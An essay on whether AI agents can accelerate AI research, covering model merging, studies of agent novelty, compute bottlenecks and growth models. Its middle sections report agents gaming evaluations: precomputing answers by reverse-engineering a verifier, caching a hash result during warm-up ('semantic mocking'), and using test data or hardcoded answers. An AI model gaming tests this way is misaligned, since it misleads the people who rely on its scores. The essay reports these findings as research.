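Suppose two models started with the same weights, w₀, and then one trained on mathematics and the other on Japanese. One common method, task arithmetic, adds both sets of changes to the original:

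w = w₀ + λ[(w_maths − w₀) + (w_Japanese − w₀)],

where λ controls the size of the combined change. If a weight was originally 0.50, and training moved it to 0.58 in the mathematics model and 0.46 in the Japanese model, the merged value with λ = 1 is 0.54. The two changes partly cancel out. If this happens to many important weights, the merged model loses some of both skills.

In *Model soups*, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) averaged the weights of versions of an image model trained with different settings. Their best method, another greedy search, added one version at a time and kept it only if accuracy on held-out images did not fall. The resulting model reached 90.94% accuracy on ImageNet, a record at the time, and took no longer to run than a single version.

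Evolutionary search can choose how to merge existing models. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024), Akiba and colleagues at the company Sakana AI used it to merge a Japanese language model with two mathematics models. The merged model solved 52% of a set of mathematics problems in Japanese, while the best of the three original models solved 30%. The gain came from the combination, because the problems required both Japanese and mathematics.

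All three models descended from the same base model. This matters because two networks trained from different random starting points may learn the same features but store them in different places, so averaging their weights mixes unrelated parts. Developers can sometimes rearrange one network to match the other, but models with different architectures are much harder to merge. Merging therefore works best for combining separate improvements to one model, and it can't by itself produce a new design such as the Transformer.

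### Choosing a method

The methods differ most in how soon they find out that a combination has failed.

| Method | What it combines | Feedback it needs | Where it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature-based discovery | Findings that share an intermediate link | A later experiment or trial | Too many plausible links that turn out to be false |
| Evolutionary program search | Ideas from several programs | A score for every new program | Repeated edits, and programs that fit only the visible tests |
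| Greedy autoresearch | Successive changes to one program | A short training run for each change | Changes that help only together |
| Retrieval-based idea generation | A problem and a method from another paper | Ratings, and eventually an experiment | Proposals that look original but don't work |
| Model merging | Weights of related trained models | A test of the merged model | Conflicting changes and incompatible models |

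A population search suits problems where each test takes little compute and the effect of one change depends on the others. If each test needs a large training run, a developer may be able to run only a few dozen, and GEAR's results suggest that a greedy search could do just as well as a population search in that case. Retrieval is more useful when an agent has run out of ideas in its own field.

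Developers can also use these methods together. For example, AlphaEvolve lets users include research papers in the language model's instructions, so a retrieval system could suggest methods from other fields for a program search to test. The search could then use ideas from more distant fields, and the retrieved ideas would get the experimental test that IdeaScientist's proposals lacked.

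## Do AI research agents invent methods or rearrange old ones?

An agent can raise a score by inventing a method, rearranging known ones or exploiting a flaw in the test, and the score doesn't show which it did. To find out, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined the winning solutions in *Beyond Final Scores*. They gave seven models 36 engineering tasks, including training models, speeding up software, solving puzzles with code and writing fast programs for graphics processors. Each task had a deliberately weak starting program, an expert's reference solution, a verifier and a time limit of 2 to 12 hours. Every model attempted every task three times, for a total of 756 runs.

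The team kept the best of every three attempts, which left 252 solutions. Claude Opus 4.8 read the code changes, edit history and agent's notes for each solution, then assigned it to one of eight categories. The team checked by hand every solution the model labelled novel.

| Type of solution | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Several known techniques stacked together | 111 | 44.0% |
| Exploiting the scoring | 16 | 6.3% |
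| Novel approach, confirmed by hand | 3 | 1.2% |
| The other five categories, such as tuned settings or a single textbook algorithm | 122 | 48.4% |

Stacking was the largest category for every model. In one text-search task, Claude Opus 4.7 built an inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each word, and then added about a dozen known speed-ups over more than 20 rounds. It received the maximum score, but GPT-5.5 did too with little more than the index, so any gain from the extra speed-ups did not show up in the verifier's score.

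### Three novel solutions and sixteen shortcuts

GLM-5.2 produced one of the three novel solutions, a circuit that compares two numbers without spare working bits. It combined a way of splitting and restoring values with Fredkin gates, which swap two bits depending on a third, and algebraic normal form, a standard way of writing logical functions. Kimi-K2.7-Code treated the task of predicting a video's next frame as a problem of estimating how parts of the picture move, shifting them accordingly and correcting the remaining error.

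LongCat-2.0 tried to ruin an image network's accuracy by flipping as few bits in its weights as possible. The standard method ranks weights by how strongly each affects the error. LongCat instead identified a few bits in the batch normalisation layers that act as a bottleneck for the whole network. The classifier's instructions included a very similar reframing as an example of novelty, which may have made this solution easier to recognise as novel.

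None of the three introduced a new basic component. In this respect they resemble the Transformer, though they are far less important. Li and colleagues describe them as familiar components used in ways the standard approaches don't suggest. The circuit and the video predictor are recombinations, while LongCat's solution is closer to a discovery about how the network works.

Agents exploited the scoring more than five times as often as they did something novel, and GPT-5.5 accounted for eight of the 16 cases. In one task, agents had to calculate how many edits separate the two strings in each of a million pairs, as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4.7 received full marks for one solution by working out how the verifier generated its "random" strings, calculating all the answers during the warm-up and looking them up once the clock started.

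Agents can also carry shortcuts from one task to another. In a separate experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote down lessons from one task and used them on others. One lesson was a trick it called "semantic mocking". In a task to speed up a cryptographic hash, it stored the answer during the warm-up and returned it during the timed test. Its best score rose by 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the calculation was no faster.

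The count of three novel solutions out of 252 may be too low. The researchers checked only the solutions that Claude had labelled novel, so they would have missed any that it wrongly labelled standard, and Claude had been told to choose a standard category when in doubt. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) also cites evidence that language models reviewing papers pay less attention to novelty than expert reviewers do. And because the team classified only the highest-scoring of every three attempts, it would have missed an original idea that scored slightly lower.

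The tasks also gave agents little reason to invent anything, because they rewarded a higher score and each had a known good solution. The runs ended on 10 July 2026, so they don't cover later models. The most important gap is the lack of solutions by human engineers working under the same limits. All 252 solutions came from AI systems, so it is hard to say whether 1.2% is low.

### When standard practice looks like a breakthrough

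*Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li et al., 2026) tested four agents on 20 published benchmarks from 11 scientific areas, including power grids, pictures of Mars and protein sequences. The agents started from each benchmark's best published model and had 12 hours on eight high-end graphics processors to improve it. At least one agent beat the published result on every benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 improved results by 10.4% on average and Codex, running GPT-5.4, by 4.4%.

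Nearly all the gains came from standard engineering. On one Mars task, Claude Opus raised the accuracy score from 16.5 to 30.4 by replacing the original object detector with another existing, well-known one. The agents mostly tuned learning rates, changed the size of networks and added familiar training techniques. They rarely made changes designed for the particular scientific problem.

The agents also misjudged how original their ideas were. In several runs, Claude Code treated a cosine learning-rate schedule as a creative breakthrough. This schedule lowers the learning rate along a smooth curve, and researchers have used it for years. An agent that makes this mistake may spend its budget on routine changes that it treats as exploration.

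The share of ideas that count as novel depends heavily on the definition. Zhao and colleagues, who tested six models in Karpathy's autoresearch loop, counted an idea as departing from existing knowledge unless the model's reasoning attributed it to a specific source. For the four models whose reasoning they could read, 85% to 94% of ideas met that standard. Even a standard cosine schedule would count if the model didn't mention where it came from. The 1.2% in *Beyond Final Scores* is based on a definition much closer to the ordinary meaning of a new method.

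Zhong and colleagues also found that agents cheat less when they have less opportunity. In a pilot that used the original research code, agents gamed the evaluation in five of 12 tasks, for example by using test data to choose a model or by writing the expected answers into the program. The team then hid the test data and had one separate agent calculate the scores and another look for misconduct. This auditor flagged none of the main runs. The researchers all worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, and Claude was the default auditor, but auditors based on other companies' models reached the same verdicts on half the runs.

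### Why searches become narrower

Agents in the science benchmarks usually began with varied ideas and narrowed their search once something worked. For example, an agent might find within the first hour that an activation function helped, then spend most of the remaining eleven hours adjusting learning rates and random seeds. Like a greedy search, this approach misses gains that depend on a different design.

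Zhao and colleagues saw a similar pattern. Depending on the model, 22% to 48% of attempts changed a setting or group of settings that the model had not changed before. Most models returned to familiar settings more often later in the run, but Kimi K3 kept trying new ones. Models that explored more widely tended to improve more (correlation of 0.79), but with only six models this could easily be chance (p = 0.063).

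Better instructions can counteract some of the narrowing. Zhong and colleagues gave their agents three short guides. In the first, they told the agent to search the literature and act as a "crazy research scientist" who despises routine tuning. The second covered how to manage experiments efficiently, and the third was an hourly prompt to check whether the agent was still trying anything a domain expert would find interesting. With these guides, Claude Opus's average improvement rose from 10.4% to 20.1%, and Codex's from 4.4% to 8.1%.

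The guides changed the agent's ideas most clearly in a task about predicting the state of an electricity grid. Without the guides, Claude Opus cut the error by 64.4%, mainly by adjusting the training objective. With the guides, it recognised that the error measure follows from Kirchhoff's laws of electrical circuits and can be calculated without labelled examples. It trained the network directly on that measure, then used the network's prediction as the starting point for solving the physical equations, which cut the error by 91%. These techniques were all familiar, but combining them this way depended on understanding the problem.

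This success was not typical. On the grid task, Codex beat the published model by 4.6% without the guides but did 12.8% worse than it with them. One of the guides covered efficient processor use, so better ideas probably explain only part of the doubling in average gains.

*Beyond Final Scores* describes a smaller example, in which the agent was reminded after every five saved changes to consider whether progress had stalled and, if so, to try a larger change. On one task, the agent then rewrote its Python program in C, and its score rose from about 0.37 to 0.68. Rewriting a program in a faster language isn't new either, but the agent had not tried it before the reminder.

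### Do agents propose a narrower range of ideas?

Running many agents in parallel won't broaden a search if they all propose similar things. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, tested this with 219,655 research ideas in 155 areas, from medicine to mathematics. They used five language models and five ways of organising the work, from a single prompt to a tournament between competing hypotheses. Each run started with five related papers and an instruction to propose something novel. The agents could also search for other papers available at the time, except in the single-prompt version.

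An embedding model converted every idea and paper into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings had vectors pointing in similar directions. Tang and Yang could then measure how far apart the ideas were.

| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between ideas in the same area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Distance from the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most common research keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |

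The AI ideas were more alike than the human ideas in 11 of the 12 broad fields, all except mathematics. Using different language models made the AI ideas only slightly more varied. The average distance between ideas from different models was 0.570, still below the figure for human ideas.

Moving further from the starting papers didn't produce a wider range of ideas. Agent Laboratory, in which several agents discuss a proposal, was told to produce ideas unlike anything seen before. Of the five systems, it produced the ideas furthest from the starting papers (0.382, compared with 0.265 for a single prompt), but its ideas were also the most similar to one another. The agents seem to have moved away from the starting papers in much the same direction each time.

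The comparison with people is not quite fair. The human papers in the second and third rows were later works that cited at least one of the starting papers, and their authors could draw on research that the agents weren't allowed to see. They were also finished papers by many teams, whereas the AI ideas were untested proposals. Four of the five language models were fairly small, with 8 to 35 billion parameters. The fifth, GPT-5.4, produced an even narrower range of ideas, so the results don't suggest that a stronger model alone would solve the problem.

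Proposals close to existing work may still be useful for capability research. Most of the data and training improvements described earlier came from such proposals. The lack of variety is a greater problem when many agents work at once.

### Do the ideas survive being carried out?

In the first study by Si and colleagues, mentioned earlier, experts rated written ideas from human researchers and from an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones, all about language models. The researchers received ideas at random within their preferred topics, spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper. A group of 58 experts reviewed the results without knowing which ideas came from the AI.

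| Score from 1 to 10 | AI ideas: before | AI ideas: after | Human ideas: before | Human ideas: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

After execution, the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas also finished below the human ones on every measure, but these final differences were not statistically significant when each idea was counted once. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their advantage, but not that they were worse. In most cases, the scores before and after execution were only weakly related, so reviewers were poor at predicting which ideas would work.

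Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, and newer ones may propose better ideas. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of this. The team took 30 AI papers from late 2025 and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 100 new proposals based on each. A second model judged that 407 of the 3,000 proposals, or about 14%, contained at least one contribution that later human papers established and none that earlier related papers had established. The 30 papers were on busy topics, each with at least 50 later citations, and the matches depend on a language model's judgment. Even so, a fair number of the AI proposals contained ideas that human researchers thought worth pursuing.

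The study focused on the automatic checks that AI research systems use to discard unoriginal ideas. Among seven existing checks, those that rejected the most copies of old work also tended to reject the most ideas that people later published. Recombinations are especially likely to be rejected because their parts are old by definition. When the researchers inserted one existing contribution into each of 100 novel proposals, the best existing check kept 76 of them, while the researchers' own check, which judges each claim separately, kept 91.

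### Agents with an open research question

The studies so far gave agents either a score to improve or an idea to write down. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether agents could do an entire project. They gave the agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that works with tables starts receiving data unlike its earlier data. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for language model use and a separate budget for graphics processors. The original authors then reviewed the papers it wrote.

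The agents did nearly all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Originality received the highest or joint-highest mark in each review, with 3 out of 4 for the persona paper and 2 out of 4 for the other.

The agents' first hypotheses were similar to those of the human researchers, but problems began when the agents tested them. They used small or artificial datasets, dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. In the persona project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, the agent tried a few unsuccessful signals and concluded that no useful signal existed, a conclusion one reviewer called "a huge leap".

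More money or feedback would probably not have helped much. Both agents used less than half their language model budget. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults as the human experts, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of designing better experiments. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw nearly all the same failures.

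These were only two projects, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approach. Still, the results suggest that agents now find it easier to propose a plausible new combination than to decide whether a failed experiment has ruled it out. Attention, for example, might have looked like a poor idea after a small test on short sentences, because it mainly helped with long ones.

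### Scientists who use AI

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu et al., *Nature*, 2026) found that human scientists who use AI publish more papers, but on a narrower range of topics. The researchers used a language model to find 310,957 papers that applied AI among 41.3 million in the natural sciences. They measured the range of topics by converting papers into vectors and calculating how wide an area a sample of them covered.

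The narrowing appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of the smaller fields within them. Scientists who followed up on papers using AI also engaged with one another 22% less. A topic's popularity and funding were almost unrelated to where scientists adopted AI, but the amount of available data seemed to matter a great deal. Hao and colleagues suggest that AI has mostly helped automate established fields.

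AI research has plenty of data and quick tests, so by this reasoning its researchers would use AI heavily. But the study left out computer science and mathematics, and most of its evidence comes from older machine learning tools that scientists operated themselves. The study is therefore a useful comparison but weak evidence about how autonomous agents will affect AI research.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that papers using AI tended to contain more novel combinations, though this depended on how the researchers used it. Novel combinations can increase even if the range of topics narrows. For example, a thousand chemists might each combine a neural network with one of the same few large-dataset problems in a slightly different way.

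### Is rearrangement enough?

This evidence could mean that AI systems will speed up research only briefly, because agents will run out of good combinations of known methods and then have to wait for people to supply new ones. In the comparison described earlier, Karpathy's greedy loop stopped improving after 50 experiments. The Transformer also depended on attention, and it isn't clear that rearranging the methods of 2013 would have produced it.

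Most human progress may have been rearrangement too. Bazzichi and colleagues say that new ideas come mainly from recombining old ones. They mention Edison's account of thinking of a domestic lighting network by combining his light bulb with the existing system for distributing gas. The patent record suggests the same, to the extent that its technology codes are reliable. If people rarely invent new basic components, agents could still greatly accelerate research despite rarely inventing them either. Agents also don't need to invent these components as long as people continue to do so.

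Even rare inventions can matter a lot, since a single new component may make many later combinations possible. Whether agents run out of good combinations therefore depends partly on whether their own discoveries can be used to build later ones, as the simple circuits were in Arthur and Polak's simulation. Minor speed-ups for one program may not contribute to any later discoveries.

Suppose there is a backlog of 200 worthwhile combinations, people invent new components that add 20 more each year, and agents find and use 100 a year.

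| Further combinations opened up by each find | What happens to the backlog | Finds per year in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | Runs out after 2.5 years | 20 |
| 0.5 on average | Runs out after about 6.7 years | 40 |
| 0.9 on average | Keeps growing | 100, limited by testing |

Even in the first row, agents make discoveries at five times the long-run rate for two and a half years, which could matter a great deal. In the last row, they never run out of discoveries, even though they invent no new basic components. The two sides therefore disagree less about whether agents can invent than about how often their recombinations lead to further discoveries. Current evidence doesn't settle this, because most of the experiments lasted hours or days and started again from human work each time.

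A longer experiment could directly test whether rearranging existing methods eventually stops producing gains. Researchers could give agents a fixed collection of published methods, let them add their own discoveries and run them for several months. If the gains faded and recovered only when someone added a new human method, that would support the view that rearrangement has a limit, while continued improvement from the agents' own discoveries would count against it. The researchers would need to check the results on new tasks and larger models, because the agents might only have become better at exploiting one test.

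Knowing how often people invent methods would also help. Human engineers could attempt the tasks from *Beyond Final Scores* under the same time limits, and reviewers could classify all the solutions without knowing who wrote them. If about 1% of the human solutions were novel, we could infer little about the agents' potential from their low rate, but the first reading would look considerably stronger if the human rate were 10%.

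Kirgis and colleagues point out that nobody knows how much AI development depends on open-ended research rather than on improving well-defined scores. AI companies could find out by recording who proposed each idea behind a new model, how much the idea contributed and whether later methods built on it.

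## What limits how fast combinations can be tested?

When AI speeds up only some steps of research, the remaining steps increasingly determine how long a project takes. Suppose a ten-week project consists of six weeks of coding and analysis and four weeks of waiting for training runs. If AI does the coding and analysis 20 times faster, those six weeks shrink to about two days, but the project still takes 4.3 weeks. More generally, if AI speeds up a share p of research time by a factor s, the total speed-up is

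1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

With p = 0.6 and s = 20, the total speedup is about 2.3. If p stays at 0.6, the total can't exceed 2.5, however fast the AI becomes. Raising s from 20 to 200 would bring it only to 2.48, whereas raising p to 0.9 with s still at 20 would bring it to 6.9. Benjamin Jones (2025), the economist who wrote about the burden of knowledge, bases his model of AI in research on similar quantities: the share of tasks AI performs, its productivity at them, and the strength of the bottlenecks.

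The formula treats research as a fixed sequence of steps, but a researcher can start a second project while the first project's model trains, or use the time saved on coding to design better experiments. Extra labour might make up for some of the missing compute.

### Can extra labour replace experiments?

Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If L is research labour, whether human or AI, and K is experiment compute, a common formula for the combined research effort is

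F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)),

where γ is the weight on compute. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, it simplifies to 2KL / (K + L). If both inputs start at 1 and compute stays there, ten times as much labour raises research effort to 1.8, and unlimited labour raises it to 2. The table shows how much the result depends on the elasticity.

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
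|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), models of AI-driven growth usually set the elasticity between tasks at 0.5 to 0.67, based on economy-wide estimates for capital and labour. The paper itself considers values up to 0.83. At 0.83, the ceiling would be about 30 with equal weights.

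Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity for AI research directly. They assembled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies can easily replace labour with compute, they should have responded by spending a larger share of their research budgets on compute. They appear to have done so, and the estimated elasticity was 2.58.

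But larger models may need larger experiments. In a second version of the model, Whitfill and Wu replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. The cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, which suggests that they couldn't easily use labour instead. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, extra labour would achieve nothing without more experiments.

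The two versions give opposite results from the same poor data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for experiment compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. The exact fraction doesn't matter if it stayed constant, but both estimates could be wrong if it changed. The second is especially sensitive to such a change because assuming a constant fraction also holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant. The staff numbers also include people who don't do research.

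Whitfill and Wu later co-authored *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, led by Tom Cunningham of METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. That paper calls their earlier findings inconclusive. Its preferred remedy is for AI companies to randomly vary how much labour and compute each research team gets. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

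The main reply to the bottleneck argument is that researchers with more labour could adapt by choosing experiments more carefully and trying ideas on small models first. Sceptics answer that researchers eventually have to test an idea at a scale that needs a lot of compute. AI labour also uses chips that could otherwise run experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference (running models to write code) had grown 100-fold in six months.

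The elasticity largely determines whether software improvements alone could cause explosive growth. In Whitfill and Wu's model, when the elasticity is below one and compute is fixed, growth explodes only if each improvement makes later ones so much easier that even a constant team of human researchers would eventually cause explosive growth. They consider this fairly implausible.

### When small tests give the wrong answer

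Small experiments would ease the shortage of compute if their results also held for large models. If tests using a thousandth of the compute of a full-size run were reliable, a company could run 1,000 of them in place of one full-size run.

Some good methods would fail such a test. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew about 1.9-fold with each tenfold increase in computation. Suppose a new design gains on the standard design at the same rate, but is only 60% as efficient in a small test. With 1,000 times as much computation, it would be about four times as efficient as the standard design, but an agent that judged ideas by five-minute training runs would already have discarded it.

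Researchers can also make the opposite mistake, because a method may help small models but make little difference to large ones. They can guard against both errors by testing at several sizes and extrapolating the trend. But if each size uses ten times as much computation as the last, three tests together use 111 times as much as the smallest alone, and the largest accounts for 90% of the total.

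Successful changes need to be tested together because their gains may overlap, as they did in the Transformer. Testing every pair of changes is easy with a tiny model but too expensive with one near the frontier.

Small gains are also hard to distinguish from luck. Suppose that changing a program's random seed typically moves its score by 1%. To show that a new version is 1% better, with a margin of two standard errors, a researcher would need about eight runs of each version, or about 32 if the gain were 0.5%. So if agents use up the larger improvements, confirming each remaining one will take more runs.

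### How much do agents spend on checking?

In *The RSI Tax*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) measured how much computation goes into checking when agents try to improve themselves as they work. The agents could change their notes, their stored skills or the code that controls them, but not the underlying language model. The researchers tested six methods with two language models on 105 software repository tasks and 89 command-line tasks. They counted every token, the unit of text that a model reads or writes, including those used on changes the agent later rejected.

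Three of the tested methods proposed changes by rerunning the agent on tasks it had already completed. The table gives total token use, along with accuracy averaged over the four combinations of model and task set.

| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens used | Share of improvement cost spent on checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No self-improvement | 54.5% | 0.93 billion | – |
| ReasoningBank | 53.6% | 1.00 billion | None |
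| Meta-Harness | 57.1% | 2.55 billion | 74.8% |
| EvoSkill | 55.4% | 3.04 billion | 78.1% |
| RRSI | 54.9% | 2.73 billion | 93.6% |
| One short note | 59.2% | 0.95 billion | None |

The three methods with repeated checks always used more tokens on improving the agent than on doing the tasks. In one case, EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to recheck programs it had already kept and 182 million to complete all 89 command-line tasks. The method with the highest average accuracy rewrote a note of up to 2,048 tokens after failures and never tested the revision.

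Checking may still be useful despite this result. The methods judged each change on only two or four earlier tasks, so their checks were weak even though they used a lot of resources. The agents on repository tasks also lost what they had learned after every 15 tasks, which left little time for an improvement to make up for the resources spent on it. Zhang and colleagues used only one task order for the command-line tests, and they say repeated runs are needed to see whether the differences hold up.

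The percentages don't apply directly to research on training methods, where a test requires a training run as well as tokens. But an agent can write a small change to a training script in minutes, and testing it can require hours of processor time, so testing could easily take most of the time there too.

### Choosing better experiments

Better research judgement reduces the number of tests needed per success, but each success still needs at least one. If one idea in 20 works, perfect judgement could produce at most 20 times as many successes from the same number of tests. The models that Zhao and colleagues ran in Karpathy's autoresearch loop kept about a quarter of their changes, so perfect selection would give only about four times as many improvements. To gain more, the models would also need to find larger improvements.

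There is some evidence that AI judgement is getting better. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of its models' decisions with those of human researchers during AI research. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. Anthropic was assessing its own model, and the win rate doesn't show how many experiments the better decisions would save.

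METR has studied the cost of finding improvements in the NanoGPT speedrun, an effort to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, contributors made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR estimated that each 1% speed-up took roughly 16 hours of human work, or $2,500, although this figure is very uncertain. The contributors it interviewed had spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

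METR then gave AI agents up to $10,000 each to improve an already highly optimised version. They found some improvements cheaply, but progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars. This fits the picture in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026), which compares such an agent to a robot helping with an apple harvest. The robot picks the low fruit quickly, but more time doesn't help it reach the high branches. Better judgement might help agents find the harder improvements, but METR's results come from one small and unusually well-explored problem.

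### Can the feedback sustain itself?

The feedback from better AI systems to faster research could produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a self-sustaining acceleration, one that would continue without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. In their model, this happens if

return to research × effect of AI capabilities on research effort × effect of algorithms on AI capabilities

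is greater than 1. Each term is an elasticity, here meaning the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measured capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and on this scale the last term is about 6.5. The middle term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, so each extra index point has to raise research productivity by about 15%. One point is roughly the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

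To estimate the actual effect, they used a survey in which Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude models had gained 16 points since February 2025, so this works out to a productivity increase of about 9% per point, compounded. They conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough, although it seems to be getting stronger.

The conclusion depends heavily on the numbers used. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, and research inputs still only triple, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. But the fourfold gain behind that estimate is probably exaggerated, and the 1.4- to 2-fold gains that technical workers reported to METR would give only 2% to 4% per point. These per-point figures are also averages over the whole period. If the entire fourfold gain had come in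 the last eight points, the recent effect would be about 19% per point, above even the original threshold.

A 2026 METR research note by two of the paper's authors describes the calibration as very loose. It adds that the evidence for any one bottleneck isn't overwhelming, so a long and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out. Fast progress alone wouldn't settle the question, because *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows in a similar model that progress can be rapid without being self-amplifying, and that self-amplification can begin before any acceleration is visible.

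Another weak premise is that better algorithms can always replace more training compute. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme alternative in which capabilities equal compute multiplied by either algorithm quality or compute, whichever is smaller. If both are 100, capabilities are 10,000, and raising algorithm quality to 1,000 changes nothing until compute also grows. Past progress has depended partly on scale in this way, but that may be because developers were looking for methods that suited increasingly large training runs. With compute fixed, they might look for methods that make better use of small runs.

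An acceleration could also start and then fade. If AI makes half of the training process ten times more efficient but can't improve the other half, total efficiency rises by a factor of only 1.8. Some parts also have limits of their own. For example, code that already runs at 50% of the chips' maximum speed can become at most twice as fast.

The model in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) allows compute to grow. Progress in one area of research raises productivity in others, and higher economic output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, the point at which growth in the model becomes infinite.

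An earlier version, which Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025) presented as *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, helps explain why 5% matters so much. The rough condition for explosive growth was

software + 5 × hardware + production + 0.5 × other research > 1,

where each term is the share of that sector's work that AI performs. Automating all software research gives exactly 1, which is borderline. Automating 5% of everything else adds 0.325, and 0.25 of that comes from hardware research.

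The result therefore relies heavily on hardware research staying as productive as it was under Moore's law. The earlier version also had no separate term for experiment compute in software research, and its formula for combining human and AI labour did not limit how much AI could add. The 2026 paper does consider bottlenecks and finds that they don't overturn the result if automation spreads to the remaining tasks fast enough. But better chip designs still need factories and data centres. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

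The estimates for hardware and other research come from Bloom and colleagues, who found that ideas are getting harder to find. Fort and colleagues dispute this in a newer study described in EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*. Using more than four decades of company data, they found that firms get, if anything, more ideas for each dollar of research. If that also held for AI research, feedback would be easier to sustain. But part of their evidence is patents, and more patents don't necessarily mean faster progress.

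Charles Jones, who developed the "recipes" model, expects a slower acceleration because of what he calls weak links. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) assumes an elasticity of substitution between tasks of less than one, so every task is essential and the scarcest one limits total output. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, economic growth in the model reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy becomes like the computer industry, growth explodes, but only around 2060, when automation removes the last weak links.

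These dates depend on how quickly automation spreads, which is hard to measure even for the past. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks had become automated in each year, a step they call heroic. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of Jones's reasoning but expects automation to come sooner. It expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario.

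Jones and Tonetti model the whole economy, and AI research may have fewer weak links than that because people do most of it on computers. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people must still decide which hypothesis to test. That need would shrink if AI judgement kept improving. Experiment compute may be a more lasting weak link, since better judgement can reduce the number of tests but can't eliminate them.

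## How much is AI speeding up AI research now?

The best public estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. It comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR thinks AI probably caused most of the increase, but it is very unsure of both judgements. It would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3x or 3x.

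METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. METR's list of what it could see, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes test scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents and estimates of algorithmic efficiency. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material before publication, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Outsiders can therefore check only part of the reasoning.

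### How METR measured the rate

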